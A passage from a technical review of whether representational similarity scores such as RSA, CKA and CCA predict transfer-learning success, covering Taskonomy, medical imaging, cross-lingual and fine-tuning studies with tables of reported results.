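Dwivedi and Roig then tried a task from outside Taskonomy, semantic segmentation on the Pascal VOC photographs, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "dog" or "background". They initialised the encoder with the weights of different Taskonomy networks and fine-tuned it, so the results measure each source's value as a starting point, not the generality of its frozen features. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

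| Source task, from highest to lowest RSA score | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Object classification | 64.92% |
| Scene classification | 65.29% |
| Occlusion edges | 64.96% |
| Semantic segmentation (indoor) | 64.87% |
| Autoencoding | 59.01% |
| Vanishing points | 58.91% |
| None (random initial weights) | 60.83% |

RSA separates the good sources from the bad ones, which are about six percentage points less accurate, but it doesn't order the good ones by accuracy. The source with the highest score isn't the most accurate, though the good sources differ by at most 0.42 points, which could easily be an effect of the seed. The two bad sources are worse than random weights, and the RSA scores don't show where transfer starts to do harm. The name of the task isn't a reliable guide either, since the network already trained on semantic segmentation was no better than the other three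 good sources. Dwivedi and Roig suspect this is because indoor scenes differ from Pascal VOC's photographs.

Choosing the wrong source from a group of near-ties lowers accuracy very little. *LEAD* (2025), a study of model selection, measures this by dividing the accuracy of the best model in a method's top *k* by the accuracy of the best model overall. For the sources in the table and *k* = 1, RSA's ratio is 64.92/65.29, or 0.994. A method can also pick the best model even if its overall ranking is mediocre. On one dataset in *LEAD*, PACTran, which like LogME and LEEP estimates transfer using target labels, ordered only about 73% of model pairs correctly (a Kendall's τ of 0.455) but ranked the best model first. A rank correlation over all the candidates is therefore an incomplete test for someone who needs only one source.

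### A small network for the target

Like the scores in the layer experiments, RSA requires a network trained on the target task. Dwivedi and Roig trained a small one, with an encoder of four convolutional layers and a compressing layer, on about 10,000 images from a single building. For each of 14 tasks, they ranked the Taskonomy networks by similarity to the small network and then by similarity to the full-sized one. The two sets of scores had a mean correlation of 0.84 (Pearson) or 0.85 (Spearman). The correlation was above 0.97 for nearly all the 2D tasks. It was lower, but still above 0.77, for the 3D tasks, where the small networks' outputs also looked less like the correct answers.

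For Pascal VOC, the small and large encoders gave almost the same ranking (Spearman correlation of 0.96), although the small network was much worse at the task (41% accuracy, versus 61% for the large one trained from random weights). The networks didn't have to be fully trained either, since the scores after a tenth of the training steps had a correlation of 0.88 with the final ones, and after half of the steps the correlation stayed above 0.99.

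This saves computation but not necessarily labels. The small Pascal VOC network was trained on all 10,582 labelled images in the training set, and the experiments didn't test whether the ranking would hold with only a few hundred.

### Normalising the activations first

Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Duality Diagram Similarity*, looked for a score that predicts transfer better. They split the calculation into three steps: normalise the activations, compare every pair of images within each network, and compare the two resulting tables. RSA and CKA are both special cases. Using 200 images, they tried 36 combinations of normalisation and image comparison on the same 17 Taskonomy targets. The most useful change was *z-scoring*, which subtracts each neuron's mean over the images and divides by its standard deviation. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with the transfer ranking:

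| How the score compares two images | Raw activations | Z-scored activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.632 | 0.842 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.688 | 0.850 |
| Cosine distance | 0.742 | 0.864 |
| Laplacian kernel (decays with the summed absolute differences) | 0.815 | 0.860 |
| Pearson distance | 0.823 | 0.856 |

The original RSA method scored 0.767 on this test. The top score is slightly optimistic because it is the best of 36 combinations, selected on the same targets used to report the result. But all the z-scored versions in the study scored at least 0.841, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best combination.

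The dot-product version is essentially linear CKA, and its rise from 0.632 to 0.842 fits the earlier argument about variance. In the example with X = [√10 u, v] and Y = [u, √10 v], z-scoring gives all four neurons the same variance, and CKA rises from 0.20 to 1. This works only because each pattern has its own neuron. If a 45-degree rotation spread both patterns equally over X's two neurons, the neurons would already have equal variances, so z-scoring would not remove the imbalance between u and v.

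A second change subtracted the row and column averages from the tables of image comparisons, with a correction for the limited number of images. Without this step, the z-scored Laplacian version fell from 0.860 to 0.691.

The correlation with transfer also depends on the choice of images. For Pascal VOC, Dwivedi and colleagues found that the Laplacian version had a correlation of 0.77 using Pascal VOC images, but only 0.58 using Taskonomy images and 0.52 using images from NYUv2, another indoor dataset. For the Taskonomy targets, switching to either of the other datasets reduced the correlation only from 0.86 to about 0.81. The images should therefore come from the target task's own data, but they don't need labels.

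Dwivedi and colleagues also used their score to choose which block of a single network to transfer from. They compared each of the four blocks of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with the final encoder layers of the Taskonomy networks. Block 1 was most similar to the networks for 2D tasks, block 3 to those for 3D tasks and block 4 to those for semantic tasks. They then attached a new decoder to each block and fine-tuned. Edge detection worked best from block 1, surface normals and depth from block 3, and semantic segmentation from block 4, as the scores had predicted. With a network trained on Places, the prediction was right in five of six cases.

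Comparing a source's layers with the target's final layer is useful because features that help with a target may be at different depths in the two networks. The correct predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because there were only three types of task and, in the depth comparison, blocks 3 and 4 of the ImageNet network had almost the same error (0.207 against 0.208). The networks were also fine-tuned, so the results don't test frozen features.

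### Contradictory signs in sales forecasting

The Taskonomy networks share their training images and differ only in the task. In *Sequential Transfer Machine Learning in Networks*, Hirt, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) instead kept the task fixed and varied the data. They trained convolutional networks to forecast the daily sales of six restaurant branches owned by two companies. They then retrained each network, without freezing any layers, on a second branch's data, then a third's, and so on in every possible order, which made 1,950 transfers. The companies didn't want to share sales figures, so a score that needs only the networks and the target's own data would have been valuable.

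SVCCA, computed on the target branch's 2017 sales, had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the transfer gain. A direct measure of the divergence between the branches' sales data had a stronger correlation, −0.43. These two findings contradict each other, although Hirt and colleagues take the matching signs as evidence of stable results. SVCCA is high for similar networks, while divergence is high for dissimilar data. The negative signs therefore mean either that similar data helped and similar networks hurt, or the reverse. The paper defines the gain as a difference in performance but measures performance as an error, so it is unclear which reading is right.

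The correlation for SVCCA is weak, and its very small p-value is based on treating the 1,950 transfers as independent, although they all come from six datasets. For one branch, retraining a network from any other single branch gave a larger error than training from scratch (at least 24.7%, compared with 23.0%), so even the top source in a perfect ranking would have been worse than no transfer.

### Choosing source languages

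Researchers working on language models have recently studied how to choose a source language when the target language has little labelled data. They usually compare representations from one multilingual network that processes the same sentences in both languages.

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* fine-tuned each model on one language and tested it on another. CKA's poor results for recognising names in African languages were typical of its results in the paper. Over all nine combinations of model and task, its mean rank correlation with transfer was 0.10, compared with about 0.40 for the *cosine gap* and retrieval scores. The cosine gap measures how much closer a sentence is to its translation than to other sentences, and retrieval scores measure how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation.

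CKA's invariance to rotation probably explains some of this failure. In Taskonomy, a new readout could learn to undo a rotation, but here the classifier trained on the source language is applied to the target language unchanged. If the target sentences' representations were a rotated copy of the source sentences' representations, CKA would be perfect and the classifier could still fail. The cosine gap and the retrieval scores would detect the rotation because they compare sentences across the two languages directly.

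Even the better scores performed unevenly across tasks and models. In name recognition with AfriBERTa, the cosine gap ranked the best source language first for 50% of the targets, compared with 9% expected by chance. In sentiment analysis with Serengeti, it did so for 17%, slightly below the 20% expected by chance. Within each model, the gap's correlation with transfer in name recognition was between 0.37 and 0.60, but when the study pooled all three models it was −0.18, because the model with the largest gaps had the lowest accuracy. The score could help to choose a source language for a given model, but it would have been misleading for choosing between models.

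CKA did better when Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on seven tasks in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*. They gave the models four worked examples in one language and a question in another, all in the prompt, without changing any weights. CKA between the two languages' final-layer representations tracked performance much more closely than linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the relationship varied by task and model.

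That doesn't make CKA a good way to choose the language of the examples. A language's CKA with itself is 1, so CKA would always rank the target language first, but it was the best source in only about 24% of cases. Easy target languages, such as English and Spanish, also tended to be poor sources. A correlation over all pairs of languages can be high just because the easy targets are similar to many other languages, even if CKA can't rank the sources for any single target.

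Similarity scores also don't measure how well the model handles the source language. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), one model scored 0.642 when transferring from Japanese to Chinese but 0.451 in the other direction, a difference that no symmetric score could predict. Transfer in that study was better from languages in which the model already did well.

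### Choosing between pretrained models

*To Align or Not To Align* proposes a score, COMPASS, for choosing which two models to combine. It covers 72 pairs of a vision model and a language model, joined by a trained adapter, and 392 merges of vision transformers fine-tuned on different tasks. COMPASS is the product of two numbers. The first is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours on which the two models agree. The second is an estimate of how much agreement their training methods allow, averaged over other models trained in the same ways.

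On two sets of captioned photographs, COMPASS correlated with how well the joined models matched images to captions at 0.90 and 0.91 (Pearson), compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for CKA. (The lower CKA figure in the previous section comes from a separate comparison, in which every score used identical inputs.) For merging, COMPASS's correlation was 0.70, well above CKA's. Agreement about close neighbours therefore seems to predict compatibility better than agreement about the overall arrangement, at least for these two ways of combining models.

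Single-model statistics have also had mixed success. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026), the predicted order of 23 medical image encoders had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.465 with their results after fine-tuning on five tasks.

Another approach uses task similarity to reuse existing results. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) predicts a model's rank on a new task as a weighted average of its known ranks on other tasks, with more weight on the tasks most similar to the new one for that model. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) estimates task similarity from written descriptions and class names alone.

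Earlier transfer results can help choose a source language even without a representation score. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that the best source languages for part-of-speech tagging were also good choices for parsing, and vice versa. Choosing by results on the related task often lost less accuracy than choosing by linguistic similarity. But results on either task were a poor guide to choosing source languages for topic classification, so this method works only when someone has already run the transfers for a sufficiently similar task.

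## Similarity before and after fine-tuning, and the gain from pretraining

Ranking source tasks by similarity usually requires a separate network trained on the target task. A third use of the scores needs only one network. Researchers record a layer's activations on inputs from the target task before and after fine-tuning the network on that task, then compute the similarity of the two sets. If the activations have hardly changed, they conclude that the target task reuses the layer's features, and that the features are therefore general. The AstroVink study used this method to choose which blocks to freeze.

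Some researchers also expect reuse to explain the *transfer gain*, the improvement over training the same network from random weights. Several experiments have tested this, mostly on medical images, and similarity predicted the gain poorly.

### What a shared starting point changes

A layer may be similar before and after fine-tuning only because training changed it little. For example, a network fine-tuned for zero steps has a similarity of 1 at every layer, whatever the target task. But when two networks start from different random weights and end up with similar layers, something about the tasks or the architecture must have caused the similarity.

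Early layers also change little when a network starts from random weights and has no pretrained features to reuse. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights, used CKA to compare each layer before and after training, and found that the early layers changed least. They therefore warn against interpreting small changes in early layers without a comparison. The obvious comparison is the same network trained on the target task from random weights. Subtracting the before-and-after similarity of this network from that of the pretrained network gives the stability that pretraining adds.

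The score does respond to whether the target task can use the pretrained features. Goerttler and Obermayer fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 networks on 5,000 images whose labels they had randomised to different degrees. With correct labels, the early layers hardly changed. The more random the labels, the more these layers changed, and with completely random labels the network ended up closer to its original untrained state than to its pretrained one. When they trained from random weights instead, the early layers changed less with random labels than with correct ones. A large change in an early layer can therefore mean that the network has learned structure or discarded it, depending on its starting weights.

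Even a layer that doesn't change at all may bring no benefit. Write acc(tuned) for the accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network, acc(frozen) for the accuracy in the frozen transfer test, and acc(random) for the accuracy after training from random weights. Then

acc(tuned) − acc(random) = [acc(frozen) − acc(random)] + [acc(tuned) − acc(frozen)].

The left-hand side is the transfer gain. If fine-tuning leaves the copied layers unchanged, the fine-tuned network's upper layers would work just as well on frozen copies, so freezing need not reduce performance and the second bracket can be zero. The first bracket can still be large, zero or negative. High similarity before and after fine-tuning is therefore evidence about how much freezing reduces performance, not about whether pretraining helped.

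### Seven medical datasets

Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, directly compared similarity with the gain from pretraining. They used two published ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a similarly sized collection of radiology images. They fine-tuned both on seven medical datasets and trained the same architecture from random weights.

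They measured performance by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With two classes, AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Unlike plain accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on where one sets the threshold for calling a case diseased. The table shows the mean AUC over five splits of the data, with the gain over random weights in brackets:

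| Target dataset | Images | Random weights | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 480 | 64.3% | 64.9% (+0.6) | 62.7% (−1.6) |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 85.2% | 94.3% (+9.1) | 91.0% (+5.8) |
| Mammograms | 3,568 | 68.3% | 75.4% (+7.1) | 74.3% (+6.0) |
| Knee MRI | 5,222 | 93.2% | 96.5% (+3.3) | 97.3% (+4.1) |
| Chest X-rays | 5,856 | 97.9% | 98.7% (+0.8) | 98.7% (+0.8) |
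| Lymph node tissue | 10,000 | 83.2% | 92.9% (+9.7) | 87.5% (+4.3) |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 95.8% | 97.4% (+1.6) | 96.2% (+0.4) |

For each source and dataset, Juodelyte and colleagues computed the CCA similarity of each layer before and after fine-tuning and compared it with the gain from pretraining. They found no correlation at any layer. Networks whose features changed less didn't gain more. On the knee scans, for example, the RadImageNet network changed more than the ImageNet network and also gained slightly more. Juodelyte and colleagues also found no correlation when they first trained only the new classification layer and then fine-tuned everything, although this procedure raised the ImageNet network's AUC on all seven datasets.

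With only seven datasets, Spearman's ρ would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The gains are also hard to compare. A network trained from random weights already reached 97.9% on the chest X-rays, so pretraining could add at most 2.1 points there, while the thyroid results had standard deviations of 7 to 9 points across the splits.

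The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, may also have affected the gains. Juodelyte and colleagues fixed it at a low 0.00001 for all experiments, although they recommend a higher rate for RadImageNet. Networks with random weights may also need a higher rate, and if so, some of the gains in the table are too large. Even so, the study is evidence against a strong and dependable relationship between similarity and gain, the kind needed to predict the gain on a new dataset.

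### Different layers, similar predictions

Juodelyte and colleagues also compared the two pretrained networks with each other. CCA similarity between the networks fell after fine-tuning on the same dataset, although the researchers had expected it to rise. The early layers were no more similar than those of two untrained networks. In the first layer, ImageNet pretraining had produced filters that were clear Gabor-like edge detectors, while RadImageNet pretraining had produced fuzzier patterns. Neither set of filters changed much during fine-tuning. The two networks still had comparable AUCs in most cases.

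They also tended to make the same mistakes. Juodelyte and colleagues measured how often both networks classified an image correctly or both got it wrong. If two networks have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and make independent mistakes, this happens with probability

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

which is 0.82 for two networks that are each 90% accurate. After fine-tuning, average agreement was above this level on every dataset. Some of the agreement may come from images that are difficult for any network, or from misleading cues that both networks learned.

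Juodelyte and colleagues present the dissimilar early layers as evidence against Magill and colleagues' assumption that well-trained networks converge on features that suit several tasks. Quite different layers did work about equally well on these tasks, as the theory allows. But the comparison with untrained networks is weaker evidence against the assumption than it sounds, because CCA can give untrained layers very high scores. The learning rate was also so low that two networks with different starting points had little chance to converge.

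### When similarity and benefit move together

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues had already questioned the role of feature reuse in medical imaging in *Transfusion* (2019). They trained ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and four smaller convolutional networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina, and some of the same architectures on 223,000 chest X-rays. On the retina data, ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 96.4% to 96.7% and the smaller networks' AUC by at most 0.1 points. On the X-rays, pretraining improved performance for some diseases and reduced it for others.

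Raghu and colleagues then used CCA to compare representations before and after training. ResNet-50's lowest layers changed very little, whether it started from pretrained or random weights. Relative to the random-weights baseline, pretrained features were clearly more stable only in the lowest two stages, and they concluded that any meaningful reuse was limited to these stages. Fine-tuning erased some of the pretrained Gabor filters in one of the small networks, which performed about as well as the same network trained from random weights.

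Matsoukas and colleagues argue that this was a special case, because it covered only convolutional networks and very large datasets that look nothing like ImageNet. They tested five medical datasets of different sizes on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Each network started from random weights, from full ImageNet weights, or from new random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights in each layer ("scale only" in the table). The results below are for ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S:

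| Target dataset | Images | ResNet-50: random / scale only / full weights | DeiT-S: random / scale only / full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 3,662 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
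| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

(The retina figures measure agreement with the correct grade of disease, the skin figures are recall, and the others are AUC, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

For ResNet-50, pretraining made little difference on the two largest datasets, and on the lymph node images 0.011 of the 0.012 gain came from scale alone. On the skin lesions, which look most like ImageNet photographs, the gain was 0.131, and scale alone made performance worse. DeiT-S gained from the features themselves on every dataset.

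Matsoukas and colleagues report a strong correlation between feature reuse and the gain from pretraining, but much of that correlation follows from how they define the two. They measure reuse by how far transferring the full pretrained weights outperforms transferring only their scale, and the gain by how far the full weights outperform random ones. Transferring only the scale often gave similar results to random weights, so the two measures are nearly the same. Their more independent evidence is that the transferred weights changed least during fine-tuning where the gains were largest.

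The amount of target data could also produce such a pattern. With more data, Matsoukas and colleagues found that layers began to diverge from their pretrained state earlier in the network, so similarity fell. The gain falls too. Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 on retina datasets of different sizes:

| Training images | Random weights | ImageNet weights | Gain in percentage points |
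|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 0.1 |

The pretrained features were identical in all four rows, so their generality can't explain why the gain shrank. Similarity and gain may therefore rise and fall together across datasets of very different sizes without one causing the other. Juodelyte and colleagues used only small datasets, which may partly explain why they found no correlation.

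### Gains without the old features

Raghu and colleagues introduced the scale-only test that Matsoukas and colleagues later adopted. On the large medical datasets, scale-only initialization made ResNet-50 learn considerably faster than ordinary random weights did. With 10,000 retina images, it also raised the final AUC from 93.3% to 94.4%, or 1.1 of the 1.5 points that full pretraining added. In the matching experiment on 3,662 retina images in the table above, scale accounts for only 0.003 of a 0.043 gain, so the share due to scale varies a good deal between studies.

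In another test, Raghu and colleagues filled ResNet-50's first layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula and gave all the other layers random weights. This sped up training as much as copying the first layer from ImageNet. The features themselves helped in this test, but they didn't have to come from pretraining.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, separated features from simpler statistics by cutting the target images into square blocks and shuffling them. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes and textures that pretrained features could detect. With single-pixel blocks, only the distribution of colours remains. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on shuffled photographs, clip art and quick sketches, and trained the same networks from random weights for comparison.

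On the photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage comes from visual features. It did not shrink on the sketches. Pretrained networks learned the shuffled images at a fairly steady rate whatever the block size, while networks trained from random weights slowed down sharply with smaller blocks. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that low-level statistics of the data also contribute to the benefit of pretraining, mainly by helping optimisation.

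They also started fine-tuning from networks saved at different points during ImageNet pretraining. The gain in training speed levelled off after about ten epochs of pretraining, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. So faster training and better final accuracy are partly separate benefits, and a similarity score can't show which of them a network received.

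### Why similarity and gain come apart

One reason is that training settings affect similarity directly. Lowering the learning rate or stopping early keeps a layer closer to its starting point without making its features any more useful. Network size also matters. In ResNet-50, Raghu and colleagues found that the similarity of two networks' first layers before training strongly predicted their similarity afterwards (R² of 0.75 and 0.84), even when both networks started from random weights. They did not find this in a much smaller network. A large network can apparently learn the task without changing its first layer much.

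Useful features may also need to change during fine-tuning. Suppose a pretrained layer is X = [√10 u, v] from the earlier example, and the target task is to tell day from night, which depends only on v. Fine-tuning might strengthen v and weaken u until the layer is [u, √10 v]. Between the layer before and after fine-tuning, CKA is 0.20 but CCA is 1, so whether the layer appears to have been reused depends on the choice of score.

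Neyshabur and colleagues provide evidence of useful change in real networks. They computed CKA for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays:

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

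At every depth, the two fine-tuned networks were more similar to each other than to the pretrained network they started from. Random drift alone would have made them less similar to each other than to the original, so fine-tuning must have changed both in many of the same ways. The low scores in the first row therefore reflect a good deal of consistent adaptation, not a failure to use the pretrained features.

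Neyshabur and colleagues took weighted averages of the weights of two fine-tuned networks. The resulting networks performed about as well as the originals, and occasionally slightly better. When they did the same with two networks trained from random weights, performance collapsed. Pretraining thus seems to lead different fine-tuning runs to the same region of good solutions, even though the activations change substantially during fine-tuning.

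The absolute CKA values should be read with caution. The third row is close to zero even in the first layer, whereas Kornblith and colleagues found high similarity between the early layers of separately trained networks. Matsoukas and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 learned similar features from different initial weights, except in its final layers. Differences in how each study computed CKA may explain the discrepancy. Comparing the first two rows is safer because both come from the same calculation.

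### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Using a different fine-tuning method can also change how far a network moves. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Their benchmark, FewTrans, draws tasks from ten image datasets, with 2 to 15 classes per task and at most ten training images per class. To avoid tuning on validation images that a real user wouldn't have, they averaged the predictions of networks trained with a range of settings.

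In the deepest layers, full fine-tuning reduced CKA with the pretrained network much more than LoRA did, even though it changed the weights less. The size of the weight change per block was 0.01 to 0.07 for full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. A small change in the weights can accompany a large change in the activations, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

Full fine-tuning had no advantage over LoRA in Luo and colleagues' own results, although they write that it "consistently outperforms" such methods and attribute this to the larger change in deep layers. With the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, average accuracy was 81.0% for full fine-tuning and 81.2% for LoRA, well within the margin of error. In a second comparison, on matched tasks, LoRA averaged 77.66% and full fine-tuning 76.81%. LoRA was better by a statistically significant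 margin on four of the ten datasets, and full fine-tuning on none. (The paper gives 600 tasks per dataset for this comparison, but its p-values and effect sizes fit a sample of about 50.) Changing the deep layers more did not improve accuracy here and may have slightly reduced it.

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, found something similar in models that process amino acid sequences. They fine-tuned 14 models on six prediction tasks, either in full or with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the fixed weights as 4-bit numbers. QLoRA changed the representations less than full fine-tuning did, as measured by CKA, but still kept more than 90% of full fine-tuning's performance for many combinations of model and task.

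Zeisler and colleagues also predicted each protein's properties from the ten proteins most similar to it within a layer. These predictions were generally worse after QLoRA, especially in the later layers. So the smaller change left the layers less well organised for the task, but the models' trained outputs made up for most of the difference. Neither study compares the two methods with training from random weights, so they relate the amount of change to final performance, not to the gain from pretraining.

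### Language models

Recent work on language models has mostly examined which layers change and which matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find which connections inside a model each task depends on, they estimated how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with the emotional words masked. They then checked that corrupting the top-ranked connections did much more damage than corrupting the same number of random ones.

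The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of each model, whatever the task. The amount a layer changes therefore doesn't reliably show how important it is to the task.

Li and colleagues also tested whether transfer is better between tasks that share important components. For 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, they fine-tuned models on the first task and measured performance on the second. In Qwen2 and both Llama models, the more components the two tasks shared, the more performance on the second task fell. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Two tasks can therefore interfere with each other even when they rely on the same parts of a model.

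The amount of change may also depend more on the model than on the target. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA between the layers of a pretrained model to find where its representation changes abruptly, and reports that fine-tuning modifies those layers most. If one can predict which layers will change before choosing a target task, the amount of change can't purely measure how well a layer's features suit that task. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* chooses layers by how much they change their input. This worked better than simple rules, though it slightly reduced performance on every task with Gemma-7B.

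### The case for the scores

These results don't rule out similarity as a measure of generality in the 2014 sense. The frozen transfer test keeps the copied features fixed, whereas the transfer gain comes from fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The two gave different results in the 2014 experiment, where copying the upper layers reduced accuracy if they were then frozen but improved it if they were fine-tuned.

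Raghu and colleagues found an even clearer difference on the retina data. They froze ImageNet layers up to various depths, trained the rest, and compared the results with those from networks with frozen random layers. The ImageNet features were much better than random ones, so they were useful for diagnosing eye disease. Yet fine-tuning them improved on training from random weights by only a fraction of a point, because with so much data a network could learn equally good features from scratch. A score that rated these layers as general would have correctly predicted the result of the frozen test but overestimated the gain from fine-tuning. On the chest X-rays, the frozen ImageNet features had a smaller advantage over random ones.

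There is still little evidence that before-and-after similarity predicts the frozen test. Raghu and colleagues measured both on the retina task but didn't calculate how closely they agreed from layer to layer. There is also reason to expect similarity to underestimate how well some frozen layers would transfer. If a layer barely changes during fine-tuning, the target task probably didn't need it to change much, provided that the learning rate was high enough to allow it. But if a layer changes a lot, freezing it might still have hardly reduced performance, because new upper layers could have compensated.

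## Tests of the scores against behaviour, and what distorts them

The frozen transfer test is too slow for checking a similarity score on thousands of layers, so large comparisons use faster measures of behaviour, such as the accuracy of a linear probe or the predictions of the whole network. Other studies have found several factors that can raise or lower a score without a matching change in what a layer can do.

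### Differences in score and differences in accuracy

Ding and colleagues began by requiring that the distance between two representations be small when the networks differ only in their random seed, and large when one representation has lost information that a task needs.

The test of the first requirement compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. PWCCA failed because it placed the seventh layers of two models further apart than a seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, a seventh layer was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Under Procrustes distance, a layer was closer to its counterpart only than to layers four or five away in its own model.

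For the second, they deleted principal components (a layer's directions of variance) from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They recorded when the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between seeds, and how well a linear probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones:

| Score | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the seed baseline | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
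|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe had already lost 17 of its 30 points above chance by the time the CKA distance exceeded the seed baseline, so the missing-direction problem occurs in a real model.

Ding and colleagues then turned both requirements into a single procedure. From a set of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy, A. For every other representation B, they calculated the distance d(A, B) and the accuracy difference |acc(A) − acc(B)|. The rank correlation between the two lists shows how well the distance tracks performance. They applied this to 30,480 examples from BERT models and from ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Spearman's ρ:

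| What varies | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | accuracy on sentences where word overlap misleads | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
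| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

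(PWCCA has no results for ResNet-14 because the layers had more neurons than there were images.)

CKA did best when depth varied and clearly worst when components were missing, while PWCCA did the reverse. Procrustes distance was usually close to the better of the two. The fourth row is the most encouraging for transfer, because distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted how differently the models would behave on unusual ones. But accuracy on the unusual sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. On the antonym, numerical and corrupted-image tests, where accuracy varied less, none of the scores predicted behaviour well.

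The high correlations in the first two rows call for the same caution as the order of the four layers in the Poisson experiment. Probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so counting the layers between A and B might have predicted the differences about as well as the scores did, but Ding and colleagues don't include that comparison.

Probe accuracy is also a weaker reference than retraining, because a probe misses information that several new layers could extract, and because Tamkin and colleagues found it a poor guide to which of BERT's layers matter in fine-tuning. Two layers can have the same probe accuracy while getting different sentences right, so equal accuracy does not mean that the layers are interchangeable. The networks compared in each row of the table had all learned the same task, so the results show how the scores respond to changes of seed,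 depth and missing information, but not how they respond to a change of task, which is what a test of generality needs to measure.

### ReSi, a benchmark with 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader benchmark, with six tests, 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

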